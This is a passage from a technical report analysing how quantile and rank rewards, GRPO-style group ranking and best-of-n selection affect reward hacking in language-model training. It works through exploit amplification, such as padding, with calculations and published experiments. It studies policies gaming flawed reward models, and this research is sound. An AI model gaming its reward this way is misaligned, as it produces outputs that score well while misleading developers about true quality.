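The 1/β bound assumes a fixed comparison set, whereas GRPO and GOPO compare each response with the current policy's responses. An exploit that the reward model ranks highest stays at the top either way, but the comparison set affects how strongly training favours the exploit and whether that pressure ever ends.

### When the pressure ends

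Suppose a policy's typical response outscores 98 of the 100 reference samples for a prompt. Its quantile reward is 0.98, so no change can add more than 0.02. At β = 0.1, that increase raises a response's probability by a factor of only about 1.2. Once a padded answer beats all 100 samples, more padding adds no reward.

In a group drawn from the current policy, some response always ranks first. If all eight responses are padded and the reward model scores padding higher, the most padded one gets +2 and the least padded one gets −2. The next group is likely to contain more padding, and its responses are again ranked only against each other. GRPO without ranks behaves similarly, because some response always scores above the group average unless all scores are equal.

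*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) tests both kinds of comparison set. Its method trains a model to produce in one draw what best-of-n selection would pick from n draws, using estimated quantiles as part of the training signal. The reward levelled off with a fixed reference policy but kept rising with an "anchor" policy that was regularly replaced with the latest model.

The moving anchor is useful because it allows heavy optimization in small steps. Applying best-of-n selection to a policy that already performs it is equivalent to best-of-n² selection from the original policy, and M rounds are equivalent to best-of-n^M. With n = 2, twenty rounds are equivalent to picking the best of about a million responses. Sessa and colleagues warn that too large an n eventually causes overoptimization, and they conjecture that a reward based only on rank is more robust to reward hacking. The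 conjecture has some support when the reference is fixed, because no response can then become more than n times as likely. With a moving anchor, that limit grows to n^M after M rounds.

### Resetting the reference

At β = 0.1, one round of optimization on the quantile reward raises the share of the exploit that outscores every ordinary response from one in a million to one in 100,000, where it stays if the reference is fixed. If the developer instead makes the newly trained policy the reference after each round, for both the quantiles and the KL penalty, the exploit's share grows tenfold each round while it remains rare. It reaches 0.01% after two rounds, 0.1% after three, 1% after four, 9.5% after five, 61% after six and 99.8% after seven.

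These figures are this report's own calculation, not a published result. Each round's share of exploits is fed back into the earlier formula to get the next round's share. The same kind of calculation can separate the effect of moving the comparison set from that of moving the KL reference. The table gives the exploit's share after six rounds, except in the third row, which gives the share once training settles.

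| Comparison set | Reference for the KL penalty | Share of exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | Original policy | 0.001% |
| Original policy | Reset each round | 0.006% |
| Current policy | Original policy | 0.2% |
| Reset each round | Reset each round | 61% |

In the second row, six rounds have the same effect as one round at a sixth of the original β, so the exploit becomes about 60 times as likely.

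The third row needs a new formula, because the reward now depends on the policy being trained. Let H(u) be the share of the current policy's responses that lie at or below quantile u of the original policy. A response at u then earns H(u), and the optimum under the KL penalty must satisfy H′(u) = exp(H(u)/β)/Z. With H(0) = 0 and H(1) = 1, the solution gives

share from the top fraction p = 1 + β · log(p + (1 − p) · exp(−1/β))

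Ranking responses against the current policy raises the largest factor by which a response can gain probability to β(exp(1/β) − 1). At β = 0.1 that is about 2,200, compared with 10 for a fixed comparison set. The limit of 10 depended on many ordinary responses getting nearly as much reward as the exploit. As the policy improves, good ordinary responses fall toward the middle of the ranking and their reward drops, while the exploit still ranks highest. At the same β, an exploit that makes up the top 1% of the original policy's responses grows to 54% of all responses, compared with 9.5% for a fixed comparison set.

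GRPO and GOPO come closest to the third row of the table when they retain a KL penalty to a fixed reference policy. GOPO's ranks run from −2 to +2, four times the range used in the table, so a given β restrains the policy only a quarter as much.

However, training can only reinforce an exploit that it samples. Choi and colleagues draw eight responses to each of 128 prompts per step, so 500 steps produce 512,000 responses. An exploit with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each response might never appear in such a run, but one with a one-in-10,000 chance would appear about 50 times even if training never made it more likely.

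### One outlier among eight responses

GRPO's z-scores already limit how much an outlier can gain. Within a group of G responses, the z-scores sum to zero and their squares sum to G, so no z-score can exceed √(G − 1). A response reaches that limit when all the others have the same lower score. For eight responses, the limit is √7, or about 2.65, whether the outlier's raw score is 10 or 10,000.

The next table shows such a group. The ranks are evenly spaced and scaled to the same variance as the z-scores, so the comparison doesn't depend on GOPO's ±2 endpoints.

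| Raw score | z-score | Rank, unit variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.47 | −1.53 |
| 0.2 | −0.44 | −1.09 |
| 0.3 | −0.41 | −0.65 |
| 0.4 | −0.38 | −0.22 |
| 0.5 | −0.35 | +0.22 |
| 0.6 | −0.31 | +0.65 |
| 0.7 | −0.28 | +1.09 |
| 10 | +2.64 | +1.53 |

Ranking reduces the outlier's advantage by about 42%. This is modest compared with applying quantiles to raw rewards under a KL penalty, which could cut the exploit's share from 99.98% to 0.001%. The reduction is larger in bigger groups. With 64 responses, the highest possible z-score is 7.9, while the top rank, scaled to unit variance, never exceeds √3 (about 1.73) in a group of any size. Choi and colleagues prove a related limit on the size of the policy update, which is fixed under ranks but grows slowly with group size under z-scores.

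Ranking changes the advantages of the other seven responses more. The outlier squeezes their z-scores together, and ranking spreads them out again, so the policy learns to prefer the 0.7 response to the 0.1 response. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) identifies the outlier's effect on the rest of the group as a structural weakness of group-relative training, since one unsupported score shifts the baseline for every other response. It assesses each response in two ways and gives unreliable scores less influence before normalizing. Unlike ranking, this can reduce the outlier's own advantage below what a top response would normally get, provided the two assessments disagree about the outlier.

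GOPO's ±2 endpoints complicate comparisons with GRPO. Choi and colleagues give a formula for G responses in which GOPO's average squared advantage is 4(G + 1)/(3(G − 1)) times GRPO's, or 1.71 times for eight responses. They link this to larger updates and a faster rise in KL divergence. Some of GOPO's reported gain in training speed may therefore come from the scaling rather than the use of ranks.

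In a group of two responses, standardizing the scores gives the same values as standardizing their ranks: +1 for the higher score and −1 for the lower, whatever the gap. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that GRPO with groups of two depends only on which response scored higher. Ranking before standardizing also makes no difference in larger groups if the scores take only two values, such as pass and fail, and tied responses share the average of their ranks.

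### Small differences become full-sized ones

Suppose eight answers are equally good, but the reward model adds 0.01 points for each extra sentence of padding, so their scores run from 0.50 to 0.57. Scaled to unit variance, their ranks run from −1.53 to +1.53, the same as if the scores ran from 0 to 70. With raw rewards and β = 0.1, this bias would multiply the odds of the most padded answer over the least padded one by at most about 2. If the reference policy's scores all lie within this range, the quantile reward can raise that factor to about 22,000. Ranking against a fixed comparison set stretches the score differences only once, while ranking within each group stretches them again at every training step, however similar the responses have become.

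GRPO's z-scores also magnify small differences when all the scores in a group are close, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call the result an "illusory advantage" in *Pref-GRPO*. They study image generation, where reward models often give nearly identical scores to similar images, so tiny differences produce large updates. They blame this for the reward hacking they observed, which made images over-saturated with one reward model and unnaturally dark with another.

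Wang and colleagues' remedy is to have a second model compare every pair of images in the group, and to use each image's win rate as its reward. This spreads the rewards out, but it doesn't make small differences count for less. If the comparisons put eight images in a consistent order, the win rates are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. After standardization, the best image gets an advantage of 1.53 whether it is far better than the rest or barely distinguishable. The method's main advantage over ranking the old scores is that a judge that sees both images may order them more accurately. Wang and colleagues argue that clipping the advantages would weaken the updates without removing the push towards unreliable gains in score. Ranking doesn't remove that push either when the order is unreliable.

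Random noise affects responses near the middle of a group most. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus independent Gaussian noise, and examines how often a response above the group's true average appears to be below it. For a group of eight, with noise as large as the true spread in quality, the model gives an error rate of 14% for a response one standard deviation above average and 39% for a response a quarter of a standard deviation above. When one outlier compresses the z-scores of the other responses, such mistakes have little effect on training. Ranks restore the gaps between those responses, which helps if the order is right and amplifies the noise if it isn't.

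*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives an example from recommender systems, where the reward for recommending an item is the share of people who named it. If only one recommendation in a group matches a named item, GRPO gives it the same advantage whether one person out of 40 named that item or all 40 did. Ranks would do the same. One run with this averaged reward diverged, and its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. Another run, on a different model and with a length control, trained normally, so the paper treats this amplification of small rewards as a worst case.

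Making a misleading reward term smaller may not help either. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studied agents that earned a bonus for correctly predicting their next observation. When every attempt in a group fails the task, the bonus can account for most of the remaining differences in reward, and normalization enlarges those differences. Training collapsed at every bonus size tested over a tenfold range. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) notes that removing the division by the standard deviation, or dropping groups in which every attempt fails, can prevent the collapse. Ranking would not prevent it, because when attempts differ only in their bonus, any bonus size above zero puts them in the same order.

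### GRPO as a tournament

A response's in-group rank depends on the other responses in the group as well as on the response itself, which changes what GRPO optimizes. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyses all rewards that depend on the other responses in the group and treat them symmetrically.

For an ordinary reward, subtracting the group's average reduces noise without changing the direction of the expected update. But if the reward depends on the group, changing one response also changes the others' rewards. To raise the group's average reward, training should credit a response with its own reward plus its effect on the others' rewards. The theorem shows that GRPO instead subtracts that effect, with a weight of 1/(G − 1). A response therefore gets more credit for lowering the others' rewards as well as for raising its own,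 as in a zero-sum tournament.

This can defeat the purpose of a reward, such as a bonus for differing from the other responses. In groups of two, both responses receive the same bonus, so it cancels out. Gao and colleagues tested this by training a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the spread of answers in opinion surveys. With GRPO and groups of two, the model collapsed onto the majority answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. With a corrected method that adds the effect on other responses, the error was 0.08.

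The theorem also covers ranks, because the paper treats win rates within the group as a special case and ranks are determined by win rates. Without ties, GOPO's rank advantage is 4w − 2, where w is the share of the other responses that a response outscores. The average win rate is always one half, so no change in the policy can raise it. The corrected method would therefore leave ranks with no training signal. GRPO still has a signal because it rewards each response for beating the others. A quantile against a fixed reference policy is an ordinary reward, so the tournament effect doesn't arise.

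Gao and colleagues describe win rates as "harmless alone" under GRPO. The expected update still favours responses that beat more of the other responses, and it differs from the update for an ordinary reward only in being larger by a factor of G/(G − 1), where G is the group size. This matters if a developer combines ranks with another reward, such as a length penalty, because the ranks then count 14% more than intended in groups of eight and twice as much as intended in groups of two.

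"Harmless" here refers to the effect of the group comparison, not to errors in the reward model. If the ranks come from a single score and there is no KL penalty, the winning strategy is always to give the highest-scoring response. Training moves the policy towards that response even if it is padding, while the average rank stays at zero.

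## Best-of-n experiments, which use only the order of scores

No rank transform removes ordering errors, but we can't derive how often real reward models make them among their highest-scoring responses. Best-of-n selection tests this directly, because it picks the same response whether the scores are raw, passed through a sigmoid or replaced by their ranks. If true quality falls as n grows, errors in the size of the scores can't be the cause, and ranking the scores first would not have prevented the fall.

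### What the selection measures

The highest of n independent draws lies below quantile u with probability uⁿ, so the selected response has density n·u^(n−1) on the quantile scale. Averaging the quality curve g(u) over this density gives the expected true quality of best-of-n. In the earlier example, where worthless padding fills the top twentieth of the scale, average quality is 0.45 with one candidate, peaks at 0.62 with four, and drops to 0.07 with fifty.

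Averaging the logarithm of the same density gives the KL divergence from the reference policy:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The divergence grows slowly, from 5.9 at n = 1,000 to 10.0 at n = 60,000.

Best-of-n picks the top-scoring response no matter how far ahead it is, so it can't show whether a score of 7.0 would do more harm in training than a score of 0.95. A bad result under best-of-n shows that ordering errors matter, but removing size errors could still help.

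Sampled quantiles are a slight exception, because all responses that score higher than every reference sample tie at 1. If selection breaks these ties at random, choosing from thousands of candidates using 100 reference samples is only about as selective as best-of-100. This limits optimization but doesn't correct the order of the scores.

### The scaling curves of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are too expensive for measuring quality at many levels of optimization, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of responses and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter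 GPT-3 policy against each proxy.

Under best-of-n, the average gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for fitted constants, the gain in gold score followed

gain = d · (a − b·d)

The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results of tests up to n = 60,000. The constant b, which governs the decline, shrank steadily as the proxy model got larger. More preference data also helped, although below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance.

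One riddle from the experiment, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", illustrates an ordering error. With 10 candidates, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which it scored 0.23. With 100 to 1,000 it picked a description of a tornado (0.90), and with 30,000 a sentence about potholes (0.95). A transform that trims outliers would not help here, because the proxy ranked the right answer below wrong ones. The gold model scored the tornado −0.34 and the sponge 0.48, but it scored the pothole 0.55, so it also made an ordering error. A fall in gold score is therefore good evidence that two reward models disagree, and somewhat weaker evidence that people would judge the answers to be worse.

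Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. Ordinary noise doesn't explain it. They prove that if gold scores are normally distributed and the proxy adds independent, normally distributed noise, the expected gold score always rises with the proxy score.

### Selection compared with reinforcement learning

The same paper also optimized the policy by reinforcement learning on the proxies' unranked scores, in most runs without an explicit KL penalty. The gain then followed d · (a′ − b′ · log d), which has its own constants and bends down more gently. The table shows how much gain remains beyond the peak under each formula.

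| KL divergence, as a multiple of its value at the peak | Best-of-n: share of peak gain left | Reinforcement learning: share of peak gain left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 | −195% | 0% |

Best-of-n loses all of its gain in quality when divergence reaches four times its value at the peak, whereas reinforcement learning still has most of its gain. But quadrupling the divergence takes many more candidates. If quality peaked at 32 candidates, the gain would vanish at about 59,000. Reinforcement learning also needs far more divergence to reach a given proxy score, so the table doesn't show that it hacks less.

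Comparing the methods at equal proxy scores is fairer. They then look much more alike, and reinforcement learning eventually peaks at a higher gold score than best-of-n. If the size of raw scores had been a major source of harm, we would expect training on them to do worse than selection by order alone. The result is only weak evidence against the transform, since the two methods differ in many other ways.

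Unlike training, best-of-n selection can't create new exploits. It returns only responses that the reference policy can already produce, each at most n times as often as the reference policy does. A batch of 60,000 candidates contains a one-in-a-million exploit only about 6% of the time. Reinforcement learning samples from the updated policy after each step, so it can reach exploits that the reference policy would practically never produce. Best-of-n experiments may therefore miss the worst ordering errors that training would find.

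Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, reran the design with current models: a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached. The peak rose roughly in line with √(log M), even when noise reversed a third of the labels, so more data improved the proxies' ordering of responses, but slowly. If gains were exactly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as much data would raise the peak by only 40%.

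They also replaced best-of-n with exponential weighting by raw score, which is the optimum under a KL penalty, and computed it on the sampled responses. The peak followed the same law. This is only weak evidence that using the size of raw scores does no harm, because the test could hardly have detected the harm that a ceiling on reward prevents. An exploit that occurs once in a million responses would be expected in the response pool of about one of the 128 prompts.

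### When more candidates make the answer worse

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) examine when true quality must rise and then fall as n grows. They convert proxy scores to quantiles and differentiate average true quality with respect to n. A small increase in n moves probability from responses below quantile e^(−1/n) to responses above it. At n = 50 this quantile is about 0.98, so increasing n raises average true quality only if the top 2% of responses by proxy score are truly better, on a suitably weighted average, than the rest.

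They prove that true quality either moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once. If the quality curve rises and then falls at the top, the turn is a peak, and every n beyond it amounts to reward hacking. If the curve falls first and rises at the top, selection lowers true quality at first and raises it as n grows further.

The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose that responses between the 0.90 and 0.99 score quantiles and in the top 0.01% are good, and all others are bad. Best-of-n then returns a good response 71% of the time at n = 25, 6% at n = 500 and 63% at n = 10,000, so quality rises, falls and then rises again. The conclusion holds when true quality, plotted against score quantile, rises and then falls only once. A developer who has found one peak can't assume that quality keeps falling beyond it, or that a later rise will last.

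In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues used 60,000 responses that a 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote to one summarization prompt, and a reward model scored them. They set true quality equal to this proxy score except in a top slice, where they made quality fall as the score rose. As n increased, best-of-n improved at first and then got worse.

Even when the errors affected only the top 5%, a softer selection method gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from around 50 candidates onwards. The damage appears this early because the best of 50 candidates falls in the top 5% about 92% of the time.

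They also tested trained reward models as proxies. These had 44 million parameters and were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. Each proxy then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some settings, they made a quarter of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement among annotators. Hacking appeared in only some runs, and in those runs true reward peaked at a moderate n. In runs where the proxy always conflicted with true reward, the untrained reference policy was best.

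Best-of-Poisson, one of their selection methods, comes close to testing quantile rewards directly. It draws a random number of candidates, with a mean set by the developer, and keeps the top scorer. When scores are uniformly distributed, as they are after the quantile transform, its KL divergence is within 0.007 of the lowest possible for the same average reward. It therefore nearly matches the policy that training on quantile rewards under a KL penalty would reach at its exact optimum. In the synthetic test, its true reward also rose and then collapsed.

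### What a better stopping point recovers

HedgeTune, the remedy that Khalaf and colleagues propose, also converts scores to quantiles, but unlike a rank transform, it needs a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores. It uses this sample to calculate the n at which true quality peaks. The true scores might come from a stronger judge that is too expensive to use on every response.

With trained proxies, choosing n this way avoided the decline. So did soft best-of-n, which draws n candidates and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ · score). A small λ makes the choice nearly random, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. With a well-chosen λ, soft selection reached the same peak as best-of-n at its best n.

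Both methods recover quality by optimizing less, without moving the tornado below the sponge in the ranking. Someone must measure true quality to know how much less to optimize. A quantile reward with a well-chosen β could do the same, but the transform doesn't show where true quality peaks.

### Regret and win rate

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, put a bound on the damage. They measure regret, the shortfall in true quality compared with some better policy. Let ε² be the average squared difference between proxy and true reward over the reference policy's responses, R the highest possible reward, and C a measure of how much more often the better policy gives its typical responses than the reference policy does. Once n is large enough, and up to constant factors,

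regret ≤ R · C · log(R/ε)/n + √(n · ε²)

The first term shrinks with n because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good response. The second grows because best-of-n can make a response up to n times as likely, so the average squared error among selected responses can be up to n times ε². If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.01, the second term is 0.1 at n = 100 and 1, the full range of rewards, at n = 10,000. The paper constructs cases in which regret grows at this rate, apart from logarithmic factors. These are worst cases, and a typical reward model may do much better.

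Best-of-n makes the same choices after any strictly increasing transform of the proxy score. So although ε² depends on the size of scores, the bound also holds with ε² computed after whichever such transform, within the same range of rewards, brings the proxy closest to true reward. The error that remains comes from responses in the wrong order, or from ties between responses of unequal quality, and this error drives the second term.

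Huang and colleagues also tested best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. True quality here is whether the answer is correct, so the result doesn't depend on a gold model's scores. With an open reward model, accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, for several language models. Their alternative method accepts a response with a probability that rises linearly with its score above a threshold. With the method's strength fixed, accuracy stayed roughly level as n grew.

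Jain, Bhattad and Ray Chowdhury (2026) point out in *Privacy Without Regret* that the win rate can hide this damage. By the proxy's scores, best-of-n beats a random response from the reference policy with probability n/(n + 1), or 99% at n = 100, regardless of the reward model's accuracy. Regret can grow with n while this win rate approaches 100%.

Their own method adds random noise to each score before picking the highest-scoring response. The noise is meant to protect the privacy of the people whose preferences trained the reward model, but it also makes selection softer. With a suitable noise distribution, the method is the same as soft best-of-n. For normally distributed errors, the win rate then levels off below 100% as n grows, and the average error of the selected responses approaches a finite limit. In experiments with four reward models, ordinary best-of-n got worse beyond some n,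 but the noisy versions did not.

When selection is soft, the size of the scores matters as well as their order. Suppose the last of the five responses from the first section, which scored 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 7.0, is padding. With λ = 1, soft selection on raw scores picks the padding 99% of the time. If the reward model had given the padding 0.95, which leaves the order unchanged, it would be picked 27% of the time. Soft selection on quantile scores picks it 29% of the time in both cases.

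## Training runs with quantile and rank rewards

Best-of-n selection ignores the size of scores, so it can't show whether discarding size reduces reward hacking in training. A direct test would train the same language model twice against the same reward model, once on raw scores and once on ranks. Both runs would continue past the point where response quality peaks, and a judge whose errors differ from the reward model's would assess responses throughout. The experiments below include parts of this design, but they mainly test which method produces better responses and focus much less on whether ranking reduces reward hacking.

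### Quantile rewards in reinforcement learning

Balashankar and colleagues trained PaLM-2 S, a Google language model, on Anthropic's preference data about helpfulness and harmlessness. They used a second copy as the reward model. They drew 100 reference responses to each training prompt, converted the scores to quantiles, and optimized with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update. They estimated that preparing the quantiles took about 29% of total training time. They repeated the training with β from 0.01 to 0.09 and plotted each policy's win rate over the reference policy against its KL divergence.

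The judge for these win rates was PaLM-2 M, a larger model trained on the same preference datasets as the reward model, so it may share the reward model's mistakes. If both had learned to reward padding, for example, the win rate would keep rising as the policy padded its answers.

Policies trained with the plain quantile reward matched or slightly beat those from competing methods on ordinary win rate. The gains were larger when each model drew several responses and kept the best one, or the worst one as a test of safety. Balashankar and colleagues report these larger gains as up to 3–8% in their published abstract.

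Both results could occur without any reduction in hacking. A policy's average quantile reward is its win rate on the proxy score, so training on quantiles optimizes almost the same quantity that the judge measures. Even if the reward model had no exploits, we would expect a policy trained on quantiles to win more often at a given KL divergence than one trained on raw scores.

Quantiles also put different prompts on a common scale. Suppose the reference policy's raw scores span 2 points on one prompt and 0.2 on another. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy for raw scores multiplies the odds of the best response over the worst by about 485 million on the first prompt and by about 7 on the second. With quantiles, the factor is about 22,000 on both. Training therefore no longer concentrates on the prompts with widely spaced scores. This could raise the average win rate without changing how vulnerable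 the policy is to any exploit.

An earlier version of the paper offers some evidence for this explanation. In that version, Balashankar and colleagues replaced the full quantile calculation with an approximation that takes less compute. It raises each raw score to a power chosen so that the prompt's median score becomes 0.5. If the median is 0.8, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.72 and a score of 0.99 becomes 0.97. This keeps the order of the scores and part of their spacing, so it rescales each prompt's scores rather than ranking them.

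Yet the policies trained this way beat those trained on uncalibrated scores by 8–12% on helpfulness, comparing the best of several responses from each model, and by 4–9% on harmlessness, comparing the worst. Matching the quantile curve at more points than the median improved results further, but matching ten points was little better than matching two. Much of the benefit may therefore come from putting scores on a common scale, which can be done without discarding their size.

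Balashankar and colleagues also measured how far raw scores were from quantiles, using 100 responses to each of ten prompts. The average gap was 0.22 before calibration and 0.02 after. They call this gap calibration error, but it compares the reward model's scores only with the model's own ranking, so a reward model that ranked padded responses highest could have a calibration error of zero.

### Would these curves show hacking?

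Plotting win rate against KL divergence could reveal hacking if the win rate fell as the divergence grew. But Balashankar and colleagues describe their plots as Pareto curves, which normally leave out any run that is worse than another on both measures. Such curves would leave out an overoptimized run, because it has a higher divergence and a lower win rate than another run.

The range of β also limits how much optimization the plain quantile reward could apply. At the exact optimum, the KL divergence for small β is close to log(1/β) − 1, which is 1.4 for β = 0.09 and 3.6 for β = 0.01. These match the divergences of best-of-10 and best-of-100. Gao, Schulman and Hilton followed best-of-n up to 60,000 candidates, where the divergence is 10.0. Hacking can appear by best-of-100 if the top of the ranking is bad enough, but milder errors could go unnoticed.

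The best function to apply to the quantile u differed by task, which is another clue about where the gains came from. In the earlier version's experiments, e^(10u) worked best for helpfulness with best-of-4 selection, while −e^(−10u) worked best for harmlessness, where the aim was to improve the worst of several responses. With exact quantiles and β = 0.1, the helpfulness function can make a top-ranked exploit up to about 2.2 million times as likely as under the reference policy, whereas the harmlessness function limits the increase to a factor of 1.4. Even at β = 0.01, the harmlessness limit is only about 2.1.

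Both functions improved the judged win rate, even though one of them removes nearly all the protection that a ceiling on reward provides. The ceiling is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the gains. It could still have helped in the harmlessness runs, but these can't be compared directly with the helpfulness runs because they used different data and a different measure of success.

### The planted-phrase test

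Balashankar and colleagues base their claim about reward hacking on a separate test in an appendix. They added a fixed phrase to the start of the preferred responses in the training data, using "Sure" for helpfulness and a refusal beginning "Sorry" for harmlessness. A reward model trained on such data can learn that the phrase itself signals a good response. At test time, they added the phrase to the unpreferred responses instead and measured how often the reward model still scored the preferred response higher.

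Calibrated reward models kept higher accuracy than uncalibrated ones, which Balashankar and colleagues take as evidence that calibration makes reward models less susceptible to hacking. However, converting scores to quantiles can't produce this difference in accuracy except through ties.

Suppose the preferred response scores 1.5, the unpreferred one would score 0.5, and the planted phrase raises the unpreferred one's score by 2 points, to 2.5. Both responses answer the same prompt, so their quantiles come from the same reference sample. Any reference response that scores below 1.5 also scores below 2.5. The unpreferred response therefore gets at least as high a quantile as the preferred one, and the reward model's mistake remains. The same holds for every pair in the test and for the median-based rescaling. One of the paper's lemmas states that calibration preserves order.

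Ties could raise the accuracy without making the reward model any better. With 100 reference samples, two different raw scores can get the same estimated quantile. If a tie counts as half a correct answer, ties pull the accuracy towards 50%. Suppose the phrase causes the reward model to rank only 30% of pairs correctly, and a fifth of pairs, chosen at random, become ties. Accuracy rises to 34%, but only because some pairs that the model had ranked wrongly now count as half correct.

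The more likely explanation is that the calibrated reward models learned to rank responses in a different order. Balashankar and colleagues note that they calibrated the models in this test with "a pointwise loss" rather than the median-based method. A pointwise loss trains a model to predict a number for each response, whereas the ordinary reward model was trained on pairs of responses with the Bradley–Terry loss. In describing the data, they also refer to training uncalibrated and calibrated reward models. So the test seems to compare two trained networks, and training with a different loss can change which response a network ranks first.

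Their account of the test doesn't specify which numbers the pointwise loss used as targets, which responses it was applied to, or whether the calibrated model started from the one that had already learned the phrase. Any of these could have affected the result. For instance, if the calibrated model also learned from ordinary reference responses, it would have seen many good answers without the phrase, which might have weakened the false association. This is a guess, and the improvement remains unexplained.

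A simple control would separate the two effects. Experimenters could convert the scores of the reward model trained on pairs to exact quantiles and rerun the test. If no scores tie, the model's accuracy must stay the same. They could then train a network on raw scores with the pointwise loss to see whether the loss alone reproduces the gain.

The test also doesn't measure reward hacking directly, because it measures the accuracy of reward models on fixed pairs of responses, and no policy optimizes against them. The result is still relevant, since a more accurate reward model probably gives a policy less to exploit. But the gain in accuracy came from whatever changed the order of the responses, and the PPO runs used a different form of calibration.

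### Regression towards a quantile target

Matrenok and colleagues used quantiles because their method, quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO), needs the exact normalizer Z that quantiles provide. They did not use the transform to reduce reward hacking.

Matrenok and colleagues start from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty and rearrange it so that each response has a target for its change in probability. Training then minimizes the average squared distance from that target:

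loss = [C(x, y) − β · log Z − β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]²

At β = 0.1, the term β · log Z is about 0.77. Compared with the reference policy, a response with a quantile reward of 1 should therefore become 10 times as likely, one at 0.77 should keep the same probability, and one at 0.5 should become about 7% as likely. The responses can come from an existing dataset, so the policy doesn't have to generate new ones during training.

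The squared loss penalizes overshooting as well as undershooting. If a padded response in the dataset has a quantile reward of 1, training raises its probability until it is 10 times as likely, and any further increase raises the loss. But an exploit that never appears in the training data has no target, so its probability depends on how the network generalizes from other responses.

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with three methods that learn from pairs of responses:

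- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses only which response in a pair is better, and trains the policy to favour that response.
- SimPO also learns from preferences, but adjusts for the length of the responses.
- REBEL fits differences in log-probability to differences in raw score.

The QRPO paper compares methods that were each trained in more than 200 settings, which varied the model (versions of Llama 8B and Mistral 7B), dataset, hyperparameters and source of the responses. It reports that QRPO consistently achieved the best reward scores and the best results on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares a policy's answers with those of a baseline. The reward scores are proxy scores, so they can't reveal hacking by themselves. AlpacaEval 2 is a more independent measure of quality.

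DPO already ignores the size of the gap between two scores, so QRPO's lead over DPO can't come from discarding magnitude. REBEL, which uses raw scores, is the closest to a control. But REBEL learns from pairs and QRPO from single responses, so a difference between them could come from either the quantile transform or the single-response training.

The coding experiment shows how hard it is to separate these effects. The reward was the share of test cases that a program passed on problems from LeetCode, a site for programming practice. Starting from a Llama 8B model with an average pass rate of 20.9%, Matrenok and colleagues obtained these results:

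| Method | What it learns from | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | Which response is better, adjusted for length | 22.3% |
| REBEL | Difference in raw scores | 26.1% |
| DPO | Which response is better | 30.2% |
| QRPO | Quantile of each response | 32.7% |

The two best methods both discard reward magnitude, but so does SimPO, which did worst. Extreme scores can't explain REBEL's shortfall, because the reward is a pass rate, which never exceeds 100%. QRPO's lead over DPO is 2.5 points, slightly more than the sum of their reported uncertainties (±1.0 and ±1.4 points). The experiment tested coding performance with a reward that measures success fairly directly, which leaves less room for hacking than a learned reward model does.

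### Lower length bias without ranks

The QRPO experiments came closer to measuring hacking in their analysis of length bias. Matrenok and colleagues found a strong length bias in policies trained with DPO or SimPO, although SimPO made responses shorter overall. They did not find a strong bias in policies trained with QRPO or REBEL.

This result favors QRPO but is not evidence for the quantile transform, because REBEL has the same advantage and uses differences between raw scores. Matrenok and colleagues attribute the advantage to using a robust reward model's scores directly instead of converting them into preferences.

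One possible mechanism involves near-ties. Suppose two answers score 0.50 and 0.51, and the longer one is ahead only because of a slight bias in the reward model. DPO uses the same label as it would for scores of 0.1 and 0.9, so many such pairs together train the model to write longer answers. REBEL uses the difference of 0.01, so it favours the longer answer only slightly. QRPO usually gives both answers the same quantile if it has few reference samples. With three samples whose scores are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance that at least one falls between 0.50 and 0.51 and separates the two quantiles is about 3%.

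If this explanation is right, it counts against the methods that rely most heavily on order. A pairwise comparison, as in DPO, ranks two responses and turns even the smallest gap in score into a full preference. A quantile against a fixed reference sample does this much less when the sample is spread out. In-group ranks are closer to DPO, since responses are ranked against one another and any difference in score moves them a full step apart. The length results don't test this prediction.

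Both groups that used quantiles found that more reference samples improved performance. Balashankar and colleagues tested the median-based version of their method and saw no gain from calibrating with one sample, some gain with seven and the best results with 100. Matrenok and colleagues saw a similar improvement with more samples.

For true quantiles, a larger sample raises the score at which the reward reaches its maximum, so the policy has more reason to seek out the responses the reward model scores highest. Judged quality might have fallen if those responses had mostly been exploits. It rose, which is mild evidence that the reward model's ranking near the top was still useful, though larger samples also make the quantiles less noisy across the whole scale.

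### Ranks within each group

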